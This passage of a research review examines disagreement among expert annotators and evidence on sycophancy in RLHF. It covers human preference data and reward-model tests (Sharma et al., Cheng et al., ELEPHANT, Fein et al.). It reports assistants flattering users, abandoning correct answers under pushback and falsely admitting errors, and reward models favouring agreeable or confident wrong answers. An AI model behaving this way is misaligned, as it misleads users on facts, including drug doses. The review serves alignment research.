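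One psychiatrist can be stricter than another without preferring different answers. Suppose psychiatrist A gives two answers a 4 and a 5 for boundaries, and psychiatrist C gives them a 2 and a 3. Their ratings are two points apart on both answers, which lowers the ICC, but in a comparison they would both choose the second answer. A reward model trained on comparisons gets no information about how strict an annotator is.

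The boundaries factor is an extreme case. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, so she would score both answers the same in about 85% of randomly chosen pairs. Her ratings contain little information about which answer is better, and that alone keeps the ICC low. Jafari and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 for boundaries, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. A constant gap in strictness between the psychiatrists would also make alpha negative. The ICC is slightly above zero, which implies that the psychiatrists' rankings of the answers were, on average, weakly similar.

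Part of the dispute may come from the wording of the scale. A 4 for boundaries requires both a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. An answer that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI meets only the second requirement. Such an answer was good enough for A but not for C. If the scale had asked about each requirement separately, they could have agreed about what the answer contained and disagreed only about whether an AI must disclose what it is.

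The harm ratings have low reliability for a different reason. On the rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm and 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. The paper's discussion of the results reverses this, treating C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 as a sign that she saw the most harm in the answers. The psychiatrists almost certainly followed the rubric, since otherwise all three thought that typical answers from these models would gravely injure people. C was therefore the most lenient about harm and the strictest about empathy and boundaries, and B was the strictest about harm. Correcting the direction doesn't change the reliability figures, but it undermines the paper's account of C as consistently seeing the answers as dangerous and inadequate.

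Most answers scored near the safe end of the harm scale, so there was little variation between answers for the psychiatrists to agree about. If the researchers had added some answers that gave lethal doses, all three psychiatrists would presumably have scored them 1, and the ICC would have risen even if the other scores had stayed the same. The study measures how well experts distinguish between fairly good answers, which is still relevant because a developer improving a modern assistant needs to make the same distinctions.

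More psychiatrists would make the average rating more stable. If new raters differ from each other as much as these three do, the reliability of an average over $n$ raters is

$$\frac{n \times \text{ICC}}{1 + (n-1) \times \text{ICC}}$$

Reaching 0.75 would take 14 psychiatrists for severity of harm and 32 for boundaries. The researchers object that even a stable average may be one no expert would defend. For example, if A gives an answer a 4 for boundaries and C gives it a 2, the average is 3. The rubric defines a 3 as a partial disclaimer with mildly over-directive advice, which neither psychiatrist thought described the answer.

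The study didn't collect comparisons or train a reward model, so its warning that reward models would learn the raters' quirks is a prediction. A researcher could partly test it with the study's data by counting how often two psychiatrists' ratings put the same two answers in opposite orders. Four models answered 90 messages, which gives 540 pairs of answers to the same message.

### Are the highest-stakes answers the most disputed?

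According to the study's abstract, the psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm than about those in any other category. The researchers measured disagreement as the average distance of an answer's three ratings from their mean, averaged over the eight factors. Ratings of 4, 4 and 5 give a deviation of 0.44, and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67.

The mean deviation was 0.598 for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for those about ADHD. The difference is about 0.14 points (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256). Seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm.

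But answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations had a slightly higher deviation, at 0.602. Substance use and eating disorders can also be fatal, yet their deviations, 0.482 and 0.469, were close to that for ADHD. Disagreement also didn't rise steadily with symptom severity. It was 0.552 for high-severity messages, 0.497 for moderate ones and 0.512 for mild ones. Each risk had only nine messages, and the headline test compared nearly the highest of ten figures with the lowest. If the researchers chose that pair after seeing all ten, the gap is more likely to have arisen by chance than the test indicates.

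Compared with the other six risks, the psychiatrists did disagree more about suicide, self-harm, hallucinations and delusions. These may share more than danger. In each, the assistant has to decide how directive to be with someone who may not welcome direction, and the researchers suggest that the psychiatrists differed on this. The deviations also combine all eight factors, so the extra disagreement could be about empathy or disclaimers rather than harm.

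### Physicians and missing information

A much larger set of expert judgements comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well assistants handle health conversations. Physicians read an answer and judge, yes or no, whether it meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases.

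The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Nearly every case had only two graders, and graders said yes 77% of the time, so two graders answering independently at that rate would have disagreed on about 35%. This gives a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of about 0.36.

Unlike the psychiatrists, the physicians rarely differed in overall strictness. The grader's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in the decisions. Narrow yes-or-no criteria may leave less room for personal standards than a five-point empathy scale.

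A separate group of physicians had labelled the kinds of uncertainty in many of the prompts. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases when the prompt contained no uncertainty, 13.4% when the only uncertainty was in medical knowledge itself, and 28.0% when the prompt was unclear or lacked information. The man who asks "How many of these can I take?" doesn't name his tablets, so his question belongs to the group on which physicians disagreed most often.

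The surprising finding about medical uncertainty comes from physicians grading answers, so it doesn't mean that they agree about treatment when the evidence is mixed. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty. Criteria about hedging had the lowest rate of disagreement, at 19.2%.

High stakes affected how often physicians disagreed less than missing information did. They disagreed on 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals, slightly above the average, and on 30.0% of those about asking the user for context. Disagreement was a little more common in emergency medicine than in family medicine (24.1% against 20.8%), but no two specialties differed reliably.

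Missing information may also explain some of the psychiatrists' disagreement. In her interview, B said she had to imagine who was receiving each answer and that another rater might imagine someone else. If A pictures an adult with a supportive family and C pictures an isolated teenager, they may disagree about an answer even though they agree about how to treat either person. More background in the prompt would settle that kind of dispute.

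It wouldn't settle most of the disagreement, though. In HealthBench, the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether graders split, and no other feature that Borgohain and Mariathas tested explained much more. Some of the rest may come from physicians judging the same case differently at different times. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

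### How well clinicians agree in other datasets

Clinicians agreed at similar rates in other recent studies. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers in serious mental health conversations and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. Physicians scoring clinical cases from the *NEJM* Healer collection agreed 77% of the time in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026).

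Raw percentages like these can correspond to very different levels of agreement beyond chance. If half the answers in OpenAI's review were desirable, 71% to 77% agreement would give a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54. If 80% were desirable, kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI doesn't report the share of desirable answers, so we can't tell from its figure whether clinicians agree less about suicide than about medicine in general.

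Experts agree most when the prompt supplies the necessary information. When the prompt contained no uncertainty, HealthBench physicians gave the same verdict in almost 87% of cases. They also agreed more about clearly good or bad answers than about borderline ones, although this is partly circular because answer quality was measured by the physicians' own votes.

Experts may also rank answers similarly but give them different marks. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts scored 50 answers to law exam questions from 0 to 10. Their scores had a correlation of 0.70 but differed by almost two points on average.

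### When experts compare answers

If raters disagree largely because some are stricter than others, comparisons should work better than ratings. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with practising lawyers. For each of 30 legal tasks, the researchers instructed a language model to produce work at three levels of quality. The lawyers scored some of the work against detailed rubrics and compared other pieces in pairs.

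The comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for the rubric scores, and took less than half as long. Pooling the judgements widened the gap. The ranking from pooled comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, against only 0.15 for the ranking from rubric scores. The psychiatrists' ratings may therefore understate how well they would agree if they made comparisons instead.

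A single comparison by an expert is still weak evidence. If every lawyer had a 66.9% chance of choosing the intended answer in every pair, two lawyers would agree on only 56% of pairs. A reward model trained on one such judgement per pair has to combine judgements across different pairs, which won't remove any bias the lawyers share.

Agreement was higher in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), where annotators compared two pieces of legal reasoning for each of 500 queries. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.615, compared with 0.147 for all the psychiatrists' ratings together. This shows that low agreement isn't inevitable in a professional field, though the tasks are too different to show that law is easier to judge than psychiatry.

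Clinicians' preferences can also conflict with their own safety ratings. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who also rated the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. The most preferred model failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 6.8% for the second least preferred model. The models answered different mixtures of questions, so this difference may partly reflect harder cases.

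The analysis of individual choices avoids some of that problem. Length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than accuracy and harmlessness did. Elhassan and colleagues class the first three as surface features, but a less complete medical answer can also be less safe, for example when it omits a warning sign. It is also reasonable to prefer the clearer of two equally safe answers. The results mean that a developer can't treat an expert's preference as a judgment of safety, though they don't prove that clinicians overlook danger.

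A reward model's score on an expert test set can also hide disagreement among experts. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on legal questions, keeps a pair of answers only if their automatic scores differ clearly and a human annotator confirms the difference. This makes the labels dependable but removes many of the pairs on which lawyers might disagree.

### What a split label means

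Whether disagreement among experts is a defect depends on why the developer consulted them. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that annotators can have three roles. They can extend the developer's judgement to cases it has no time to decide, provide evidence about something it doesn't know, or, as representatives of the public, have the authority to decide how the assistant behaves.

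A and C disagree about whether an answer must say that it comes from an AI. If the annotators' role is to extend the developer's judgement, this disagreement means that the instructions were unclear or that someone misapplied them. The developer can write a rule and correct the labels. Coyne puts OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project in this category because its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time.

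If annotators' judgments are treated as evidence, the right way to handle disagreement depends on what the judgments are about. Whether a chatbot's reminder that it is an AI prevents harm is a factual question, and a majority vote makes sense if each expert is usually right and they make mistakes independently. Experts who share an outlook are likely to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less. If the question is whether users find the reminder cold, the split in opinion is part of the answer, and the developer should keep the proportions instead of only the majority view.

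According to Coyne, annotators have authority when they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to follow their decision. Three psychiatrists are not such a sample, so they lack this authority however well qualified they are. A representative panel could settle the matter by majority vote without implying that the minority was mistaken, and low agreement among its members would not count against the panel.

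Problems arise when a developer mixes these roles. An annotator whose instructions ask only for helpful, truthful and harmless answers can't tell whether to apply company policy, her own expertise or community standards. Coyne suggests this may explain some of the low agreement in preference data. A company could also keep only the experts who share its views and then claim that independent experts made the decision. This would shift the blame for a harmful answer to the experts while the company kept control of the decision.

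Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for separate questions. For the man with the twelve tablets, pharmacists could judge the dose, the developer could decide whether the assistant must mention that it is an AI, and people like him could judge whether the tone is insulting. Jafari and colleagues propose recording each expert's outlook with her ratings and sending the most disputed answers for human review. Neither proposal determines how to combine the labels into the single score that a reward model gives each reply. If the man finds the reply with the correct limit insulting, the developer still has to decide how much weight to give his reaction.

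## What people reward when an answer contradicts them or sounds unsure

People who use assistants also help to train them, through thumbs-up ratings and votes between replies. If users give lower ratings to replies that contradict them, training will discourage corrections. Researchers have studied whether people do this by asking them to judge replies in experiments and by analyzing existing human comparisons to see which qualities people prefer. The results depend a good deal on who judged the replies, whether they had written the prompt, and whether they could check the facts.

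### Agreement in Anthropic's comparisons

Much of this research starts from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues first released in 2023. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user objected and asked "Are you sure?", the share of questions on which the assistants changed their first answer ranged from 32% for GPT-4 to 86% for Claude 1.3. Claude 1.3 said it had made a mistake on 98% of questions, including those it had answered correctly. Developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause there.

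They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public dataset. For each pair, GPT-4 labelled which reply had more of each of 23 qualities, such as being truthful, well written or in agreement with the user's views. A logistic regression then predicted the annotator's choice:

$$P(\text{first reply preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if the first reply has more of quality $i$, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much that quality counts when all the others are equal. The regression predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

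Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply people preferred, though not always the strongest. People were also more likely to prefer truthful replies. No single quality changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so between otherwise equal replies, the one that agreed with the user would be preferred at most about 56% of the time.

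A 56/44 split gives a reward margin of only 0.24, but training can magnify its effect when the drift penalty $\beta$ is small. If the base policy agrees with the man 10% of the time, training raises this to 12% with $\beta = 1$ and to 55% with $\beta = 0.1$.

The regression doesn't show that annotators rewarded false agreement. "Matching the user" includes matching preferences, so a meatless recipe for a vegetarian would count. The regression holds truthfulness constant, but only as GPT-4 judged it. The annotators were crowdworkers who, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), had to choose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves.

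### Persuasive answers to common misconceptions

To study false agreement directly, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and a podcast that debunks health fads. They generated the rest with GPT-4. They then sorted all the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true.

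In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers prepared three replies: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic reply that argued for the misconception. Each sycophantic reply was the one that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure is weaker evidence of a bias toward sycophancy than it seems, because it compares a few words of correction with the best of thousands of attempts at persuasion, and a reward model that simply favored explanations would have produced a similar result.

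Five crowdworkers then judged each pair of replies, one sycophantic and one an explained correction. They hadn't written the prompts and had to judge without the internet or other fact-checking tools. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

These judges had no reason to feel flattered, since the belief was someone else's. When they chose the sycophantic reply, they had probably found a bad argument convincing. Access to a leaflet or a pharmacist should help with that kind of mistake. The experiment doesn't test how the man himself reacts to being told he is wrong, so it can't settle whether people judge replies to their own prompts more leniently.

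### Mixed results from optimisation

The same researchers measured what happened when they optimised replies against Claude 2's reward model. Anthropic had trained that reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness, so any fault in it may not come entirely from people. They tracked three forms of sycophancy:

- Feedback sycophancy is praising an argument more when the user says he likes it.
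- Answer sycophancy is changing a factual answer to fit one that the user suggests.
- Mimicry sycophancy is repeating a user's mistake, for example discussing a poem under the wrong poet's name.

With best-of-N sampling, for N up to 32, feedback sycophancy rose while answer and mimicry sycophancy fell. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same reward model, feedback and mimicry sycophancy both rose. The researchers suggest that the choice of prompts and other training details matter, but they leave the explanation to future work.

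They also built a "non-sycophantic" version of the reward model by adding a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Best-of-N with this version consistently gave less sycophantic replies than the original did. Both versions had the same weights, so the original model could distinguish truthful replies better than its ordinary scores suggested.

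In another test, a language model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies to each misconception. Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic reply for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. A perfect judge that always preferred the truth would have done so for about 25%, because those had no truthful reply to pick. The reward model therefore failed to pick an available truthful reply for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions.

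Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed, but they pointed out that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in open models, where each model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its score after preference training.

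### When the quarrel is your own

Crowdworkers have little at stake when an assistant contradicts a stranger. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied people with more at stake. In their live experiment, 800 people in the United States each recalled a real conflict from their own lives, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business, discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds, and then rated the assistant.

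The researchers randomly assigned each participant to talk to one of two versions of GPT-4o. According to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

In two further experiments, participants imagined being the person in a conflict whom users of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. The other also varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

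The table gives the average effect of the siding reply compared with the opposing one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the reply | Would use it again | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, source varied | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
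| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the assistant more when it took their side. Neither a friendly tone nor the belief that a person had written the reply significantly affected how right they felt. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those the assistant had opposed apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had supported.

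The ratings from these experiments can be roughly converted into a preference rate, although no participant chose between two replies. The confidence interval for quality in the live chat implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points within each group. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating of the assistant that sided with the participant would be higher than a random rating of the one that opposed them about 59% of the time. That preference is modest, and not much larger than the one in Anthropic's comparisons.

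Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. The opposing replies condemned the user's actions whatever they were, and some participants had surely behaved well, so a low rating from them would be fair. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of error, because outside judges had judged the person in question to be in the wrong, and participants still rated the siding reply higher. But these participants were only playing a role.

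Participants didn't seem to notice that the assistant was favouring them. The preprint reports that they called it objective about as often when it sided with them as when it opposed them. Stanford University (2026), in its account of the study, suggests that academic-sounding language hides the flattery. When a user asked whether he was wrong to have pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model called his actions "unconventional" and attributed them to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Asking users to mark flattery down won't help much if they can't recognise it in replies like this.

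The participants also rated the assistants right after the conversation, and someone who thought the assistant wise then might change their mind after losing a friend.

### Warmth and error

Someone in distress often needs kindness more than correction, so a study that counts every supportive reply as sycophantic will misclassify comparisons in which the supportive reply was the better one.

The problem is clearest in ELEPHANT, a test that Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, built for personal advice, where there is usually no answer key. It looks for replies that protect the user's self-image. Four of its measures apply to open-ended advice:

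- emotional validation, or reassuring the user without criticism
- indirect language, such as hedges and gentle suggestions
- indirect action, such as advising the user to breathe deeply when he needs to leave
- accepting the user's framing when it is doubtful

The last of these is closest to factual error. In one example, a longboarder who had fallen several times and nearly been hit by a car asked how to become more fearless. GPT-4o offered strategies for doing so, while a human adviser pointed out that fear was valuable.

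The researchers applied these measures to 1,404 advice queries from three preference datasets. Preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than rejected ones, but the two groups didn't differ on indirect action or on accepting the user's framing. People in these comparisons therefore favoured a gentle manner, but showed no sign of favouring replies that left a bad premise unchallenged. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the later version of this analysis, which used four datasets, as finding significant but small differences.

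The measure of manner can also penalise good replies. In *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a multi-turn test of sycophancy, researchers had GPT-5.6-Luna write cold replies that would score as low as possible on validation, indirectness and framing. These replies passed ELEPHANT, but most failed a separate measure of calibrated validation, or whether a reply shows a fitting amount of understanding. Training an assistant to do well on ELEPHANT alone could therefore make it cold.

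Results on ELEPHANT also give little reason to think that preference comparisons cause this face-saving style. When Yang and colleagues ran it on the same open models, average scores were between 41% and 53% after pretraining and between about 75% and 84% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then changed them by no more than 4 points. The models had mostly learned the style by imitating example answers.

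Meng raised a related objection to the experiments on personal conflicts in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng acknowledged that the experiments establish a causal link but wrote that questions of method and interpretation remain. In their published response, Cheng and colleagues accepted that the right amount of agreement depends on the assistant's role. People expect different things of an editor, an adviser and a neutral outsider, so any single human baseline is imperfect. The baseline in the experiments was the judgement of people with no stake in the conflict, which suits an assistant that users treat as an outside opinion better than one they use for comfort.

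### Sorting agreement by whether the user is right

Researchers can't separate deserved agreement from error without knowing whether the user's claim is sound. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to determine this for three datasets of human comparisons. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to label the claim in each conversation that contained one as valid, invalid, contested or one of four other types. The model also graded each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, so the researchers could compare how agreeable the preferred and rejected replies were.

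Different kinds of people judged the replies in the three datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the crowdworkers who played the user also judged the replies. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users of an open platform, who usually compare two different models. Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, had annotators in five countries choose among four replies. The comparisons don't record whether anyone checked facts before choosing.

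| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Preferred reply less agreeable | More agreeable reply wins, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The last column follows from the others. When the replies differ, the more agreeable one wins equally often in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. HH-RLHF has a larger gap in favor of agreement, 10.6 points against 8.6, only because fewer of its pairs are tied.

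Most of this could be harmless. The next table breaks down the same gap by kind of claim, in percentage points. The gap is how often the preferred reply was more agreeable minus how often it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
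| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, annotators rewarded agreement mainly when the user had a point. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was largest when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. This fits the idea that people are lenient towards replies that excuse them, but Arena's prompts and models also differ from those of the other datasets. Some cells may be small, because the results include any cell with more than 100 comparisons. At that size, chance alone would typically move the gap by 5 to 8 points.

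In the table, annotators in all three datasets reward agreement with the user less when informed people disagree about a fact than when the user is plainly right. For moral disputes, the gap in HH-RLHF is about the same as for valid factual claims, and the gap in Chatbot Arena is larger. Disagreement among informed people therefore doesn't generally make annotators favour the user, though it may in moral disputes.

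#### Stakes and unwelcoming users

The researchers split the comparisons by how consequential the user's claim was. From low to high stakes, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and stayed close to zero in Community Alignment. A developer who had seen only one of these datasets could therefore have drawn a different conclusion about high-stakes cases depending on which one it was.

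Pressure had a more consistent effect. Preferred replies leaned further towards agreement when the user had signalled that he didn't want to hear disagreement. This is a problem for the man with the tablets, who has asked only for confirmation. If he and people like him choose the preferred replies, the reward model's training data will contain fewer examples of corrections being preferred in conversations where the user resists them.

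The problem looks smaller when the researchers flag only replies that failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. By this stricter count, preferred replies in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena were flagged slightly more often than rejected ones, and in Community Alignment the two rates were almost equal.

These figures depend on the language model's grading. It matched the majority of three researchers on 92% of 299 test cases, and the results had the same overall direction with two other graders. But a grader that shares a common misconception will label the user's claim valid and treat agreement with it as justified. The audit is also less informative about dangerous factual mistakes, because the subsets the researchers highlight don't include invalid factual claims.

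Rewarding agreement may cause errors even if the agreement is usually deserved. When users are usually right, a reward model can predict most choices by scoring agreement highly, without learning to check the claim. It will then also score agreement highly when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend that developers audit their comparisons by type of claim and rebalance them before training, so that replies correcting false claims win often enough for the model to learn from them.

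### Confident wording and hidden errors

People can also rate an honest reply lower because it sounds unsure. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking and colleagues generated replies that varied in assertiveness and complexity and asked annotators to judge them. The annotators preferred the more assertive replies.

Assertiveness also distorted annotators' reports of errors. This makes the bias harder to correct, because asking annotators to list factual errors separately doesn't remove the effect of a confident tone. Overall preference scores under-represented factual mistakes and inconsistencies, and the study offers preliminary evidence that training on these scores makes a model's replies more assertive.

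Preferring confident replies is sensible if an assistant sounds sure only when it is right, because those replies are more useful than hesitant ones. The preference becomes an error when the assistant's tone no longer matches its accuracy, and an annotator can't detect that mismatch from the tone alone.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often participants relied on an answer after different opening phrases, which gives an idea of how strongly wording affects reliance.

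| Opening phrase | Participants who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I am not confident, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Nearly all the percentages are multiples of four, so each phrase probably got about 25 responses. With so few, small differences mean little, and even the 32-point gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" may be partly due to chance. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for chance to explain.

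Relying on an answer is different from preferring it. A participant might value an honest "maybe" and still look the answer up, which would be right for a question about dosage. But nearly two thirds of participants relied on an answer phrased with "I believe it's", even though that phrase is no evidence that the answer is correct.

Both pressures can affect the same reply. If the man insists that twelve tablets are fine but hasn't said which tablets he has, an honest assistant must doubt him and admit that it doesn't know his limit. A competing reply can agree with him and sound certain. None of these experiments varied both agreement and confidence, so they don't show whether the two advantages add together or one reduces the effect of the other.

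## Direct tests of reward models: agreement, hedging, style and safety

Researchers can test whether a reward model has learned a preference for agreement or confidence from people's choices by writing replies that differ in only one way and comparing the model's scores. Experiments on people alone don't show this. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests five public reward models this way. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the model that then led the leaderboard of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a set of test questions for reward models. The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is DeBERTa, an older and weaker model that OpenAssistant released in 2023.

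Their main tests used questions with known answers from four public collections: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks) and PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong answers).

### Agreement with a wrong suggestion

The researchers first found the questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest. They then added "I think the answer is" and one of the options to the user's message, and had the model score the answers again. The suggestion doesn't change the facts, so a logically robust reward model would still score the right answer highest.

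| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |

(The names give the language model that each reward model started from and its size in billions of parameters.)

Even the most resistant model misranked nearly a quarter of the questions it had first ranked correctly. Shapira and colleagues found a similar range with older reward models, where the reward tilt favoured agreement on about a third of prompts.

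The last column helps to separate agreement with the user from instability. DeBERTa dropped the right answer on about 40% of questions even when the user endorsed it. Almost any extra sentence seems to change its rankings, so its 63% overstates how much it favours agreement. AllenAI's model almost never dropped an answer that the user endorsed, but it followed wrong suggestions 58% of the time. As a rough correction, subtracting the share of endorsed answers that each model dropped leaves about 58 points for AllenAI's model and 20 to 27 for the other four.

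AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B are the same size and start from the same family of language models, so the large gap between them probably comes from their training data or method, which a developer can change.

The researchers kept only questions that a reward model had ranked correctly, so that agreeing with a user's wrong answer couldn't be explained by reasonable doubt. Some of those correct rankings could still be luck, since a model that scored four options at random would put the right one first a quarter of the time. Luck may matter most in mathematics, because the replies state a final answer without any working. Skywork-Llama-8B agreed with 51.0% of wrong suggestions in mathematics and 11.7% on PlausibleQA. A reward model may agree more readily when it is unsure, as many assistants do, but the researchers don't report how agreement varied with the original margin between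 scores.

The pressure in this test is also mild, because the user states a belief only once. The man with the twelve tablets, who says he has always taken twelve, might object several times.

### Hedged answers and long ones

To test hedging, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. They argue that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last.

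They tested the effect of length using worked solutions to GSM8K problems. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. A language model then rewrote each correct solution to be two or three times as long, with the same final answer, which raised the average to 477 words.

The table shows how often the right answer scored above a wrong one. The first two columns average the four question collections.

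| Reward model | Direct answer | Hedged answer | Short solution | Long solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50% | 40% | 50% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59% | 28% | 79% | 68% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 73% | 46% | 75% | 68% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76% | 53% | 85% | 71% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75% | 52% | 81% | 56% |

Hedging lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, about a third of the accuracy on direct answers. The paper's text gives this as "22.6%", but its figures for each model are in points. Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, scored a hedged right answer above a confident wrong one slightly less than half the time.

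The reward models also usually scored a direct answer above its hedged version when both were wrong. This held in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question collection. In mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher only 0.7% of the time.

All these questions have a definite answer, and none leaves out information needed to answer it. If someone asks "How many of these can I take?" without naming the tablets, a good reply has to say something like "It depends which tablets you have". A reward model might score that quite differently from "I'm not entirely sure", and this experiment used only the second kind of wording.

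DeBERTa has the familiar bias toward long replies, and its accuracy rose from chance to 84% when the correct solution was long. The four newer models lost between 7.5 and 25 points in the same test. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long replies, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected.

Across the replies in RewardBench 2, however, all four newer models tended to give longer replies higher scores, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, so they don't prefer brevity in general. Longer replies may be better in that benchmark, so the correlation alone doesn't prove a bias. But a developer who applied one fixed penalty or bonus for length could correct a model on some prompts and make it worse on others.

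Uninformative details can also affect reward models. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on mathematics questions differed by 24 points depending on whether the right answer came first or last in the list of options in the user's message. On the other three collections, the difference was about 3 points or less. Scores also rose or fell slightly with how closely a reply resembled the writing of particular language models. The average correlation was about 0.1, but it reached 0.37 for one pair of models.

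### Removing a direction from the activations

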